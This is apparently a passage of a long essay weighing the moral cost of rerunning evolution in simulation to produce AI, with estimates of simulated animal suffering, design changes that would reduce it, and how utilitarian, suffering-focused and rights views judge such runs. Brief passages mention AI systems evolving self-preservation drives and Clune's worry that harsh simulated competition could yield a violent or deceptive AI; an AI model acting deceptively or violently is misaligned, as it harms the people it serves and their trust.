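The table below compares the three methods, converting animal-years into equivalent human years. It uses Rethink's mean weight for shrimp to represent sea arthropods, black soldier flies to represent insects, and chickens to represent land vertebrates. For fish, it uses the average of the carp and salmon weights. The neuron column uses the brain sizes assumed earlier, plus a guess of 20 million neurons for a typical land vertebrate.

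| Animals | Every animal counts as 1 | Rethink's weights | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 6 × 10^29 | No estimate | 2 × 10^21 |
| Sea arthropods | 5 × 10^28 | 10^28 | 2 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^22 |
| Insects | 4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 |
| Fish | 5 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^19 |
| Land vertebrates | 4 × 10^21 | 10^21 | 10^18 |

Only the figures in the Rethink column account for the chance that the animals aren't sentient. Even so, they are more than 1,000 times the neuron figure for fish and at least 100,000 times the neuron figure for sea arthropods. The gap for sea arthropods is probably too wide, because a millimetre-long copepod may have much less mental activity than a farmed shrimp.

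Grilo suggests multiplying Rethink's median weight by the neuron ratio and taking the square root, which gives shrimp a weight of 0.00017. This is a reasonable compromise for someone who trusts neither method, but there is no evidence that the true weight lies halfway between their results.

### Weighting by computation

A third kind of weight is the amount of computation a brain performs. By Cotra's figures, 100 billion worms would count as one person.

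For the whole run, the calculation uses her 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain:

10^41 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^26 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^18 years

This is the time one human brain would take to do all the computing in Cotra's estimate, in human-brain-years.

About 10^11 people have ever been born. If they lived an average of 30 years, allowing for the many who died as infants, all human life so far adds up to 3 × 10^12 years. The rerun would therefore contain about a million times as much brain activity as all of human history. An average lifespan of 20 or 40 years would change the ratio to 1.6 million or 800,000.

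A million times as much computation as in all human life so far needn't mean a million times as much experience. Using Rethink's mean probability that nematodes are sentient, the expected amount of experience is about 70,000 times that of all human life so far. Using the median probability, it is about 4,000 times.

Cotra's total leaves out fish, which matter much more in this measure than in a count of individuals. A fish with ten million neurons, each needing about 1,000 FLOP/s, would count as a hundred-thousandth of a person. Over 500 million years, 10^15 such fish would add 5 × 10^18 human-brain-years, about as much as the worms. Since fish are much more likely than worms to be sentient, they would contribute more than worms to the expected total. Including arthropods could raise that total much further.

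Weighting by computation gives far lower totals than using Rethink's weights or counting neurons. Counting neurons gives nematodes about 350 times as much weight as computation does, because in Cotra's figures a worm neuron does much less computing than a human one.

Most objections to counting neurons also apply to counting computation, and simulations add another problem. Suppose a programmer replaces a worm's neurons, which take 33 FLOP/s each, with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which take 1.2 million FLOP/s each. The new worm uses 36,000 times as much computation, but if it behaves and feels exactly as before, it can't be suffering 36,000 times as much. Using the same neuron model for the worm and the human it is compared with would avoid this problem, but the weights would then be close to a plain neuron count.

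Tarsney and Thomas make a very cautious estimate that counts only mammals, with 10^11 alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. They give every non-human mammal the weight of a mouse, which has about 1/2,875 as many cortical neurons as a human. That comes to 2.3 × 10^15 equivalent human years, or nearly 800 times all human life so far. (One of their intermediate figures is ten times too high, but their final figure is consistent with this total.) So if simulated mammals are sentient, a full rerun would contain far more experience than human history, even under these cautious assumptions.

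### Why the sign depends on net welfare

These totals are amounts of experience, so they don't show whether the rerun would be good or bad for its animals. Multiplying them by w gives amounts of welfare.

Rethink's weights give 8 × 10^22 years for fish. If there is a 35% chance that a simulation would preserve whatever feelings real fish have, the expected figure is about 3 × 10^22 years. If suffering takes up 10% of a fish's negative range on average and enjoyment takes up 11% of its positive range, w is +0.01 and the total is +3 × 10^20. If the two percentages are swapped, the total is −3 × 10^20. Nobody can measure fish welfare precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

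Both cases contain nearly the same amount of suffering, about 3 × 10^21 years of the worst human life. That is a billion times as much as if everyone who has ever lived had lived such a life. Weighting animals by their number of neurons, with the same chances of sentience, would reduce that multiple to about 300,000.

These are expected values, and the actual total would probably be far from them. If computers can't produce feeling, none of the simulated fish would suffer. If they can, and fish are sentient, nearly all of the older fish would suffer, and the total would be several times the expected value.

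Tarsney and Thomas think that average welfare among small animals is probably negative but very close to zero, because most of them live only a short time. A slightly negative average would still add up to an enormous deficit, as Kahane points out, and a slightly positive one to an enormous surplus. Average welfare may also differ between groups. If fish had good lives and copepods had slightly bad ones, W could be negative because there are so many more copepods.

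Grilo's post shows that a huge welfare total is little help when we don't know whether it is positive or negative. He guesses that soil microorganisms have bad lives and recommends expanding farmland to reduce their numbers. But he puts the chance that this is beneficial at only about 50%, and he mainly recommends more research into whether their lives are good or bad.

### What research could settle

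Fieldwork on the size of animal populations and the fate of fish larvae could narrow the estimates of N and w.

The intensity of an animal's feelings is also a matter of fact, but it is much harder to study. *Weighing Animal Welfare* notes that there is no accepted way to compare welfare between species. In *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, Fischer defends the claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than ours. He says critics would need either a reason to expect another research team to conclude otherwise or evidence that neuron counts track the intensity of feeling. Better evidence could change these weights, but whether a chicken's pain matters as much as an equally intense human pain is a question of values that even perfect knowledge of chicken brains wouldn't settle.

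People also disagree about how much enjoyment it takes to make up for suffering, and no discovery about fish would settle that disagreement. In the example above, fish had slightly more enjoyment than suffering, so w was +0.01. Someone who thinks suffering counts twice as much as enjoyment would calculate 0.11 − 2 × 0.10 = −0.09 and regard the same lives as bad overall.

The formula also lets one animal's pleasure cancel another's pain. Kahane notes that the philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that pleasure and pain in different lives simply balance. Parfit suggested that at least a hundred very good lives could outweigh one that was worse than nothing, provided the bad life didn't contain long periods of intense suffering. If the larvae of a fish that lays a million eggs can feel, and a tenth of them starve, there are 50,000 bad lives for each survivor. By Parfit's standard, even a wonderful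 life for the survivor could not make up for them.

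## Simulation designs that would need less computation or cause less suffering

In nature, a fish with a poorly designed brain usually leaves no descendants because it starves or something eats it. A programmer can get the same result by not copying the simulated fish. This is one of many ways a rerun could differ from natural evolution, and it would spare the fish a painful death.

Shulman and Bostrom list several reasons why natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Better brains often use more energy or take longer to mature, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits. In very deadly surroundings, animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much of selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as defences against parasites. The same lethal mutations keep recurring. Species also get stuck with designs that no small change would improve. An engineer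 could help them progress by using a graded series of intelligence tests.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding these inefficiencies would reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, but they couldn't say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. Starting from Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP, all the world's AI hardware would need about 300,000 years after a reduction of five orders of magnitude, and about three years after a reduction of ten. A reduction of 25 would leave 10^16 FLOP, which the K computer could perform in one second. If so little computation were enough, somebody would probably have evolved a human-level mind by accident, so a reduction of 25 is believable only for estimates based on the most detailed neuron models, if at all.

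Cotra mentions two further improvements, smaller populations and less noisy fitness signals, and considers both relatively straightforward.

### Fewer animals and fairer tests

A population a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the computing and contains a tenth of the animal-years, provided evolution takes no longer. If it takes ten times as long, both the computing and the animal-years are the same as for the full population.

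A simulation could probably use far fewer worms than exist in nature. Each letter of a *C. elegans* genome has roughly a three-in-a-billion chance of changing per generation, so among a billion worms, each of the three possible changes to a letter occurs about once per generation. Among 10^15 worms, each occurs about a million times, and most of those repeats add little.

If a million nematode species share the world's 10^21 worms, each has 10^15 on average, so cutting the simulated populations a million-fold would still leave a billion worms per species. The same cut would wipe out an ape species with 100,000 members. Even a smaller cut can weaken selection, because in a breeding population of 100, chance outweighs any advantage smaller than about half a percent. The largest cuts would therefore have to come from tiny animals, which account for most of the computing in Cotra's estimate but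 are also the least likely to suffer.

A simulation could compare brains using fewer animals if it measured fitness with less noise. Suppose a slightly better brain lowers the share of animals that die young from 50% to 49%. Distinguishing this difference clearly from chance takes about 20,000 animals of each kind, and about half of them die young. A programmer could instead put both kinds of brain through the same maze, with the same food and obstacles, so that much of the luck cancels out.

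Tests can also be much shorter than an animal's life. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that measuring an animal's competence would take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for its whole life. If a worm lives for five weeks, or nearly 900 hours, and an hour in a test arena is enough to judge its brain, both the computing and the worm-years simulated fall almost 900-fold. The reduction is smaller for clever animals because the test has to measure what they can learn, and a young crow needs many months to become good at making tools.

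Whether testing reduces suffering depends on the test. A maze with food at the end may be harmless, but testing how well a fish escapes a simulated pike could terrify the fish even if the pike never bites.

A run that selected animals by their test scores would still be a form of evolution. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and they use this to question the argument that AI systems will evolve animal-like drives for self-preservation and dominance. By similar reasoning, animals that breed according to their maze scores might gradually lose their fear of predators, since it would no longer help them reproduce.

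### Disease and early death

Removing parasites would save the computation needed to simulate microbes and immune systems, and would spare the animals much slow suffering. But there is some evidence that parasites help complexity evolve. In 2014, Luis Zaman and colleagues tested this in Avida, a system in which self-copying computer programs compete and mutate. Programs that evolved alongside parasites became more complex than programs that evolved without them.

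But the parasites need not cause illness. In 1990, Danny Hillis evolved procedures for sorting lists of 16 numbers. He also let the test lists, which he called parasites, evolve, so that lists the procedures failed to sort became more common. The best procedure he evolved with parasites needed 61 comparisons, while the best without them needed 65. A rerun could perhaps get the same benefit from puzzles that become harder as the animals improve.

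The program can remove animals that fail selection without a painful death by ceasing to run them. It could instead let them live out their lives without breeding, which would be kinder only if those lives were good. The philosopher David Pearce proposes something similar for real wildlife on his website, HedWeb, where he suggests that fertility control could replace starvation and predation in limiting populations. In a simulation, if half of each generation failed an early test, keeping those animals alive would roughly double the computing needed to simulate adults.

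A programmer could also avoid creating most of the animals that would die without breeding. Selection would still work if each pair of fish had four young instead of a million and the best two bred, although there would be less variation to select from. A program that kept a record of lethal mutations could reject a genome carrying one before building a brain from it, which would save computation and prevent a death.

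### Later starts, simpler worlds and scripted animals

Starting with a later ancestor would reduce computation by a larger proportion than suffering. A run that began 300 million years ago, around the time of the last common ancestor of crows and humans, would have 50% fewer worm-years than one that began 600 million years ago, but only 40% fewer fish-years and about 20% fewer land-vertebrate-years.

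An extreme version would start six million years ago with 100,000 apes. If an ape's brain needs a third of the computing of a human's, the run would take about 6 × 10^33 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude less than Cotra's estimate. It would contain 6 × 10^11 ape-years, about a fifth of the total years humans have lived so far. But if any simulated animals can suffer, simulated apes can. Researchers would also need a working model of an ape's brain before they could begin, which would already give them much of what the rerun was meant to discover.

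Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* discusses what could be built with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times more computing. It suggests a compromise of starting with small brains and scaling up, but spending only a fraction of the computing on the small ones. This is sensible engineering, but it shifts computing towards the animals with larger brains, which are the most likely to feel something.

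Abstract environments, such as simple games or worlds of mathematical puzzles, avoid most of the computation needed to simulate realistic surroundings. They may also cause less suffering, because a creature that only solves puzzles has no body to injure and no need to eat. However, they might produce creatures that are good only at puzzles.

Another option is to give full brains only to the animals of interest and script the rest, so that they follow simple rules as video game characters do. Scripting only the worms would still leave the fish, which on the earlier figures need about as much computing as Cotra's worms. Scripting everything except land vertebrates would reduce the total to about 2 × 10^39 FLOP. By Rethink's weights, it would also remove about 99% of the vertebrate experience, since scripted fish would be very unlikely to feel anything. But scripted animals don't evolve, so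 scripted prey would never become harder to catch.

| Change | Effect on computing | Effect on suffering | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller populations | Falls in proportion | Falls in proportion | Fewer useful mutations, weaker selection |
| Identical test conditions | Fewer animals per comparison | Fewer deaths from bad luck | The test may reward the wrong skill |
| Short tests in place of whole lives | Up to 900 times less for worms | Depends on the test | Misses abilities that take long to learn |
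| No parasites or disease | Saves microbes and immune systems | Removes much slow suffering | May slow the evolution of complexity |
| Stopping low scorers | Small saving | Removes painful deaths | Some people object to deleting them |
| Fewer young, with lethal genomes rejected | Fewer brains to run | Removes most early deaths | Less variation |
| Starting 300 million years ago | About half | Falls by less than half for vertebrates | Nobody has a specimen of the ancestor |
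| Abstract environments | Saves most of the surroundings | Probably falls | May not produce general intelligence |
| Scripts for all but land vertebrates | About a fortieth of Cotra's figure | Removes nearly all the animals | Scripted species don't evolve |

These savings can overlap, so multiplying them together could overstate the total. Once a program has replaced its worms with scripts, for example, cutting the number of worms saves almost nothing more.

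### A rerun with a millionth of the animals

Suppose a programmer keeps one in a million of Cotra's worms and changes nothing else. The computing falls to:

10^15 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^35 FLOP

On present chips, this would use as much energy as humanity uses in about 170 years. If the programmer also replaces starvation with a one-hour test, after which the program either copies a worm or stops running it, the total computation falls to about 10^32 FLOP. That would use as much energy as humanity uses in about two months, and would take all the world's AI hardware roughly 40 years.

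| | Full rerun | A millionth of the worms | With one-hour tests as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10^41 | 10^35 | 10^32 |
| Worm-years | 6 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^20 |
| Worms that ever live | 6 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |

The shorter test shortens the worms' lives but doesn't reduce the number that ever live, because each generation still needs as many candidates. Anyone who thinks the main wrong is creating and deleting sentient beings would see no improvement in the last column.

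The same cut would leave a billion fish alive at any time, or 5 × 10^17 fish-years over the run. On the earlier illustrative figures, their expected suffering would fall from a billion times to a thousand times the suffering there would be if every human who has ever lived had the worst possible life. Nobody knows how much selecting fish by score instead of by starvation would reduce the rest, but even a 99% reduction would leave ten times the suffering of all those human lives.

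Reducing the computation each run needs also makes runs more likely to happen. A civilisation with enough computing power for one full rerun could do a million of these small ones instead, and the total number of animal-years would be the same as in the full rerun. If intelligence requires as much luck as some hard-steps estimates imply, the researchers might well need all million runs.

### What existing simulations have achieved

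Simulated evolution has produced some complex behaviour without a realistic ecology. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures whose block bodies were controlled by small networks. A typical run had 300 creatures in each of about 100 generations, and the program scored them on tasks such as swimming or walking. Some swam like snakes or paddled with flippers, in a world without hunger or disease.

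Rewarding intermediate steps can make a complex ability much more likely to evolve. Richard Lenski and colleagues, also using Avida, rewarded programs for performing logical operations. The most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. This supports Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that engineers could help evolution past obstacles with a series of progressively harder tests.

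A later system generates its own tests. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, describes POET, which he and his colleagues built to evolve obstacle courses along with two-legged robots that cross them. It works as follows:

1. A small neural network learns to walk a robot across an easy course.
2. Once it does well enough, the program copies the course with a small change, such as a wider gap or a taller tree stump.
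3. The program keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for every existing network nor too easy for any of them.
4. The best network for the new course moves there and continues learning, while the original keeps practising on the old course.

Networks often got stuck on their own course until they were replaced by one trained on another course, which did much better. Clune also discusses novelty search, a method devised by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley that rewards behaviour only for being new. It can solve some problems that a direct search for the goal cannot. But Clune doubts that novelty alone could reproduce the growth of complexity on Earth, where animals also compete within each niche.

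*JaxLife* (2024) is closer to natural evolution because its agents have to survive in a shared, simplified world. They can program robots to use as tools. Rudimentary agriculture, tool use and communication emerged. In more abstract work, Sakana AI used an automated search to find new artificial worlds, some of which contained exotic flocking patterns or changing ecosystems of lifelike shapes.

These experiments show that some complex skills can evolve without parasites, or even without death in any ordinary sense. They are much weaker evidence that human-level intelligence could evolve this way, because none of these creatures is nearly as versatile as a crow. Clune predicts that researchers will learn what role environments play in evolution and use that knowledge to reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude, but nobody has yet found methods for doing so.

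In his paper, Clune also notes that evolution caused untold animal suffering on the way to general intelligence, and asks whether it would be ethical to create algorithms that do the same, even if the suffering helped to produce AI. He also asks whether society should ban such algorithms so that researchers concentrate on alternatives without suffering. He leaves these questions open and adds that raising them is risky for his career.

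Clune also gives a safety reason to avoid harsh competition. A simulated world "red in tooth and claw" might produce an AI that is violent or deceptive because those traits helped its ancestors survive. Concern for both the animals and people therefore favours gentler designs. But he warns that if brutal competition were the faster route to AI, or if people believed it was, some organisations would have an incentive to use it.

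### Building intelligence or studying nature

How much a designer can change a simulation depends on its purpose. Clune wants AI-generating algorithms both to build general AI and to learn how likely intelligence is to emerge under various conditions, including elsewhere in the universe. Saad suggests research simulations could help with Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is common.

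Predators could be left out of a simulation meant only to produce intelligence, as long as intelligence still evolved, but removing them would change the result of one meant to estimate how often intelligence evolves on Earth-like planets. Predators may have favoured larger brains in their prey, or they may have made learning less worthwhile by killing animals young. Nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger, and finding out could be one reason to run the simulation.

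Even a scientific run could leave out some suffering, such as the pain of dying, which rarely affects selection. Once a lynx has a fatal grip on a hare, the program could stop simulating the hare's brain and let a simple rule move its body for the last few seconds. Evolution would continue almost exactly as before, and the run would need slightly less computing. Skipping the brain wouldn't help much with hunger or disease, because a starving or sick animal may still recover, and what it does in the meantime affects whether it breeds.

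Scientists could also accept less precise answers. Allowing an error of about 50% in the rate at which intelligence evolves, instead of 10%, would cut the number of successful runs needed from 100 to four, and the number of animals in proportion. Small pilot runs could test how much features of nature such as disease affect the result, and the main study could then omit those that make little difference.

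### Motivation by degrees of pleasure

A simulation that needed little computation and had no predators or disease could still cause a lot of distress if its creatures learned from punishment. Penalties are common in machine learning. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders gained a point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost one if the seekers could see any of them. They learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. Those agents very probably felt nothing, but simulated animals with much more complex brains might suffer if they learned in a similar way.

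Pearce argues in HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007) that motivation doesn't need suffering, because an intelligent creature only has to respond to differences between better and worse, and it can do so anywhere on the scale from misery to well-being. Some people with lifelong depression are motivated entirely by degrees of misery. Pearce thinks future people and animals could be motivated entirely by degrees of well-being, with reduced pleasure serving the function that pain serves now. His examples include people who are almost always very happy but still respond sensibly to events.

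It is easy to make a similar change to the scores in a learning program. Suppose a simulated worm scores +1 for food, 0 for bare soil and −1 for a hot patch. Adding 2 to every score gives 3, 2 and 1, so none is negative. The best strategy stays the same if every worm lives for the same number of steps, but if a worm's behaviour affects how long it lives, the change also increases the reward for staying alive.

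However, changing the numbers may not change how the worm feels. Mayank Daswani and Jan Leike proposed in 2015 that a learning program's happiness depends on whether things turn out better or worse than it expected. Under that definition, adding 2 to every score makes no difference once the worm has learned to expect the higher scores, because a score of 1 would then be as disappointing as −1 was before.

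Philosophers also dispute whether pleasure and pain lie on one scale. Bain and Brady (2014), in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, say there is room to doubt that they are simple opposites. If they aren't, a weak pleasure might not be able to replace a pain. Ole Martin Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, defends the view that they are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. Even if he is right, moving a creature along that scale may be difficult. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that getting used to good or bad circumstances involves many different processes, including judgement and coping strategies, so there may be no single setting to adjust. This objection is stronger for people than for worms, which presumably don't have coping strategies.

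Evidence from people with unusually little pain is mixed. In 2019, geneticists described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation who feels almost no pain or anxiety. She has lived a fairly ordinary life, but has sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. Pearce could reply that she lacks a warning signal, whereas he wants to replace it with a pleasant one. Pearce (2026) claims the scientific case for his project has become much stronger since 2007, though he admits he may have been too confident about how quickly society would change.

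According to *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project*, critics of the project have mostly raised ethical objections, including lack of consent, the idea that suffering builds character, and the danger of coercive eugenics. These objections are weaker when applied to redesigning a simulated fish, which can't consent to the natural version of its life either.

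Pearce doubts that ordinary computers will ever be conscious in an interesting way, so he might think this precaution unnecessary for simulated animals.

The most serious difficulty for a rerun is that selection would shape the animals' brains, so programmers would not directly choose what the animals feel. Pearce accepts that unpleasant states evolved because they were useful. If Ng is right that a mixture of reward and punishment takes less energy than reward alone, pain could evolve again in animals that started without it. A programmer could prevent this by keeping the reward system fixed and letting only the rest of the brain evolve. That might be acceptable in a run meant to build intelligence, but it would defeat the purpose of a run meant to find out whether evolution on other planets tends to produce suffering.

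## Whether running such a simulation could be justified

A civilisation that could afford a faithful rerun would have to decide whether to create animals that starve, fall ill and eat each other about as often as animals did on Earth. The case against doing so goes roughly as follows:

1. The run will foreseeably create sentient beings with bad lives.
2. Those beings cannot consent to being created.
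3. Whoever runs the simulation is responsible for the conditions they live in.
4. The benefits go to somebody else.
5. It is wrong to create beings in these circumstances without a very powerful reason.
6. So the run is wrong unless there is such a reason.

The argument combines points that philosophers have made separately about having children, experimenting on animals and creating ecosystems.

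### Testing the argument

The claim about bad lives requires only that some lives are bad. It doesn't depend on the disputed question of whether suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature. If simulated fish can feel, 5 × 10^23 fish-years will almost certainly include many fish that starve slowly or die of parasites. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a paper about creating ecosystems on other planets, makes the same kind of argument, so that readers can accept its conclusion without taking a view on the overall balance.

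The weak point in the objection that the run would create bad lives is its assumption that the simulated animals would be sentient. On the illustrative figures given earlier, simulated fish have a 28% chance of feeling anything, so a critic should strictly say that the run risks creating bad lives. This weakens the objection only a little, because most people would want a surgeon to stop if there were a 28% chance that the anaesthetic had failed.

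Lack of consent alone does little to show that running the simulation would be wrong, since nobody consents to being born and most people think having children is usually fine. But parents are expected to give a child good prospects, partly because they can't ask for its consent first. In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, O'Brien (2021) argues that anyone who creates sentient beings has similar duties to them, including "a duty to provide our creations with a reasonable chance of flourishing".

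In the earlier example of a fish that lays a million eggs, 1,200 of the young are still alive after a month. Even if they begin to feel only then, each has a one-in-600 chance of surviving to breed. That isn't a reasonable chance of flourishing, even if the survivors have wonderful lives.

Simulated animals would struggle to stay alive, but this would be very weak evidence of consent after the fact, because selection favours animals that struggle whether or not their lives are worth living.

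A more difficult objection is that a gentler run wouldn't have been better for these particular animals. Kahane points out that small changes in when animals mate change which animals are born, so a gentler run would soon contain different fish. This means the programmers haven't made a fish worse off if its life is hard but still worth living. But the argument needs only fish whose lives are worse than not existing, and the objection doesn't apply to them.

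The programmers are responsible for what the lynxes do to the hares, even if they don't choose which hare is caught, because they chose to include lynxes and know what lynxes do. They are more like someone who puts rabbits and foxes in the same pen than like a hiker who sees a fox catch a rabbit. Researchers who didn't know that their simulated animals could feel would be less to blame, but only slightly less if they had never tried to find out.

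The benefits of such a simulation would go to others rather than to the simulated animals. The same is true of medical experiments on animals, which many people accept within limits. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia proposed six conditions for such research in their 2020 book *Principles of Animal Research Ethics*. Among other things, researchers must have no alternative method, must meet the animals' basic needs and must not make them suffer severely for long, except in extremely rare cases.

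A faithful rerun cannot meet the condition about basic needs, because hunger is one of the ways it selects which animals survive. It would also be far larger than animal research. Laboratories use perhaps 200 million animals a year, and if each lived for a year, laboratories would take 2.5 quadrillion years to match the number of fish-years in one rerun. Someone can therefore accept animal research and reject a rerun without contradiction.

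### Possible justifications

One possible justification is that the run would also create a vast number of good lives. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* makes three objections to treating "more pleasure than suffering" as a sufficient test.

- The test is too permissive. It would approve of Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the constant misery of one child.
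- It is too vague. One person may think that a surviving turtle's pleasure in eating makes up for the early deaths of most of its siblings, while another thinks that no amount of pleasure makes up for burning alive in a wildfire.
- Nobody has shown that nature passes it.

The first and third are good objections. The second is also a problem for critics of a rerun, who have to decide how much pleasure makes up for death by starvation, unless they think no amount can.

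The knowledge gained might also justify the run. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, suggests that future biologists might simulate wildlife to study evolution or the behaviour of the creatures they had made. Saad describes more urgent uses for simulations in general. Researchers could run many versions of the 21st century to see how often nuclear war breaks out, or test whether a new technology tends to destroy the civilisations that invent it. Those would simulate societies, though, while a rerun of animal evolution would mostly answer questions about biology and aliens.

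If the simulation somehow prevented a disaster that would have killed ten billion people, and each of them lived another 50 good years, it would add 5 × 10^11 years of good human life. The earlier estimate of the fish's expected suffering was 3 × 10^21 years of the worst human life, six billion times as much. Weighting animals by neuron count reduces the ratio to about two million. Unless the fish's own enjoyment made up nearly all of the difference, saving everyone alive would not be enough to justify the simulation.

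Running the simulation might be justified if it helped protect the whole future. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of human life. On that figure, raising the chance of such a future by one in three trillion would outweigh the simulated fish's suffering. But nobody could tell whether a rerun would raise or lower the chance by so little, so this is a poor reason to run one.

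A rerun was originally meant to produce intelligence, and perhaps intelligent minds are valuable enough to justify it. Kahane discusses a view he calls Rational Exceptionalism, which holds that knowledge, art and deep relationships are worth far more than simple pleasures. He thinks these goods look less impressive when compared with suffering. In his example, a screening of *La Dolce Vita* can't make even a fairly short life of unremitting suffering worth living. He also argues that we owe nothing to hypothetical intelligent beings who never exist. If he is right, we wouldn't wrong those beings by deciding against a rerun, but we would plausibly wrong the fish that starve if we went ahead.

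### How three moral views judge the same run

In the earlier case, where suffering fills on average 10% of a fish's negative range and enjoyment fills 11% of its positive range, the expected total welfare of all the fish is +3 × 10^20 years of healthy human life.

According to total utilitarianism, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. By that standard, this run is better than nothing, and it compares strangely well with other uses of the same computer. Simulating the fish takes about 1.6 × 10^41 FLOP. Using that computation to simulate people in full health would produce only about 2 × 10^18 years of welfare, allowing for the same doubts about whether simulations can feel, so the barely contented fish would count for more than 100 times as much as the people.

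O'Brien argues in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that, under total utilitarianism, a very large population of real animals with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller population of happier humans. He introduces the concept of "efficiency of welfare production" to compare species.

Yet a total utilitarian who wanted the most welfare from a given amount of computation wouldn't choose a rerun of evolution either. Fish that lived in safe tanks, with welfare at half its positive maximum and no suffering, would have 50 times as much welfare as the fish in the example, for about the same computation. So even total utilitarianism, the view most favourable to a rerun, justifies one only if its results are worth the welfare lost by not simulating the tanks instead.

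Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering. On a moderate version, which counts suffering twice as much as enjoyment, the same fish have bad lives overall. On a stricter version, no amount of enjoyment can make up for severe suffering, however many happy fish are added.

Rights-based views start from how each animal is treated rather than from total welfare. The philosopher Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that animals with beliefs, desires, memories and an emotional life have a right not to be treated merely as means. A wild lynx that kills a hare doesn't violate the hare's rights, because the lynx can't understand them, but a programmer who creates hares for lynxes to eat treats the hares as means. A rights-based view gives less protection to nematodes, which have no beliefs or emotional life as far as anyone knows and would make up most of the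 animals in the simulation.

| Type of run | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Rights-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, with slightly more enjoyment than suffering | Better than nothing, but a poor use of the computer | Wrong | Wrong |
| Faithful, with slightly more suffering than enjoyment | Wrong, unless the benefits to others are enormous | Wrong | Wrong |
| Gentle, with good lives and only mild discomfort | Good | Acceptable on moderate versions | Acceptable if nobody treats the animals merely as tools |

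Only the total utilitarian has to settle the dispute over net welfare before judging a faithful run.

### What "worth it" requires

Kahane asks whether the real evolution of life was worth the suffering it involved. His test combines two conditions. The first, from Derek Parfit, is that the good in history outweighs the suffering. The second, from Bernard Williams's reading of Nietzsche, is that the suffering was necessary, in the sense that nobody could realistically have had goods of similar value without it.

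Doing more good than harm overall isn't enough to justify a simulation, because the suffering may still have served no purpose. Suppose a hospital saves 1,000 patients in a year but lets ten others die in pain because nobody unlocked the medicine cupboard. The hospital did more good than harm, but the ten deaths were not justified, since it could have saved the 1,000 without them.

Kahane limits the comparison to realistic alternatives. People regret missing a train by a few seconds because they could have caught it, but it makes little sense to regret being unable to fly. He thinks real evolution may have had no better realistic alternative. Without a creator, natural selection was the only route to minds of any kind, and it involves suffering on a huge scale. The alternative was a universe with no sentience and, on his assumptions, nothing of value. He therefore concludes that we can regard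 the suffering as a necessary evil as long as there is a decent chance that history will turn out good on the whole.

He isn't comfortable with this. In a footnote, he asks whether we would accept a thousand-year Reich that murdered billions of people if a glorious future required it, and admits that he struggles with the question. He thinks it helps a little that most of the animals lived only briefly, which limits how much each one suffered.

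A rerun is much harder to justify, because the world already has people, art and science and would still have them if nobody ran it. If the aim is intelligence, engineers have already built capable AI without simulating starving animals, and designs that cause less suffering might produce whatever else they want.

The necessity condition is easiest to meet when the aim is to learn about nature itself. Perhaps nobody can find out how often predators lead to large brains without simulating predators. But then the suffering only makes it possible to answer a scientific question, and that answer is worth much less than the existence of everything anyone values.

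Kahane also points out that meeting both conditions wouldn't make it permissible to bring about such a history on purpose. Someone can be glad that a war led to the discovery of a drug without thinking anyone should have started the war to find it.

### The debate about seeding other planets

The closest existing debate concerns directed panspermia, the seeding of lifeless planets with microbes in the hope that a biosphere will evolve. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed in 1973 that life on Earth might have begun this way. People may soon be able to try it. According to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel, a recent proposal needs only a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores.

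O'Brien argues that such a mission would probably have negative value if sentient animals evolved. Natural selection tends to produce scarcity and conflict wherever it operates, so the senders could predict the suffering. They also could not meet their duties to the animals, which might evolve billions of years after the senders had died. Horta and Rozas share the concern about new biospheres and think similar reasoning applies to digital sentience.

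Programmers could look after simulated animals much better than that, since they can watch the animals and change the simulated world at any time. O'Brien's point about duties that nobody can meet is therefore a weaker objection to a rerun. But a programmer who lets an animal starve is also harder to excuse than someone who died three billion years earlier and couldn't have fed it.

#### Whether critics must want to remove existing wildlife

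In informal discussions, people often object that anyone who opposes new ecosystems because of the suffering in them should also want to get rid of existing ones, which seems absurd. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* calls this the logger argument, after Tyler John and Jeff Sebo's phrase for the idea of destroying habitats for the animals' own good.

The paper replies by analogy that it is wrong to conceive a child intending to abandon it, but that this doesn't mean anyone should kill orphans. Existing animals mostly seem to want to avoid death, and John and Sebo suggest that exterminating them would have bad effects on people's values. Neither point gives anyone a reason to create more animals.

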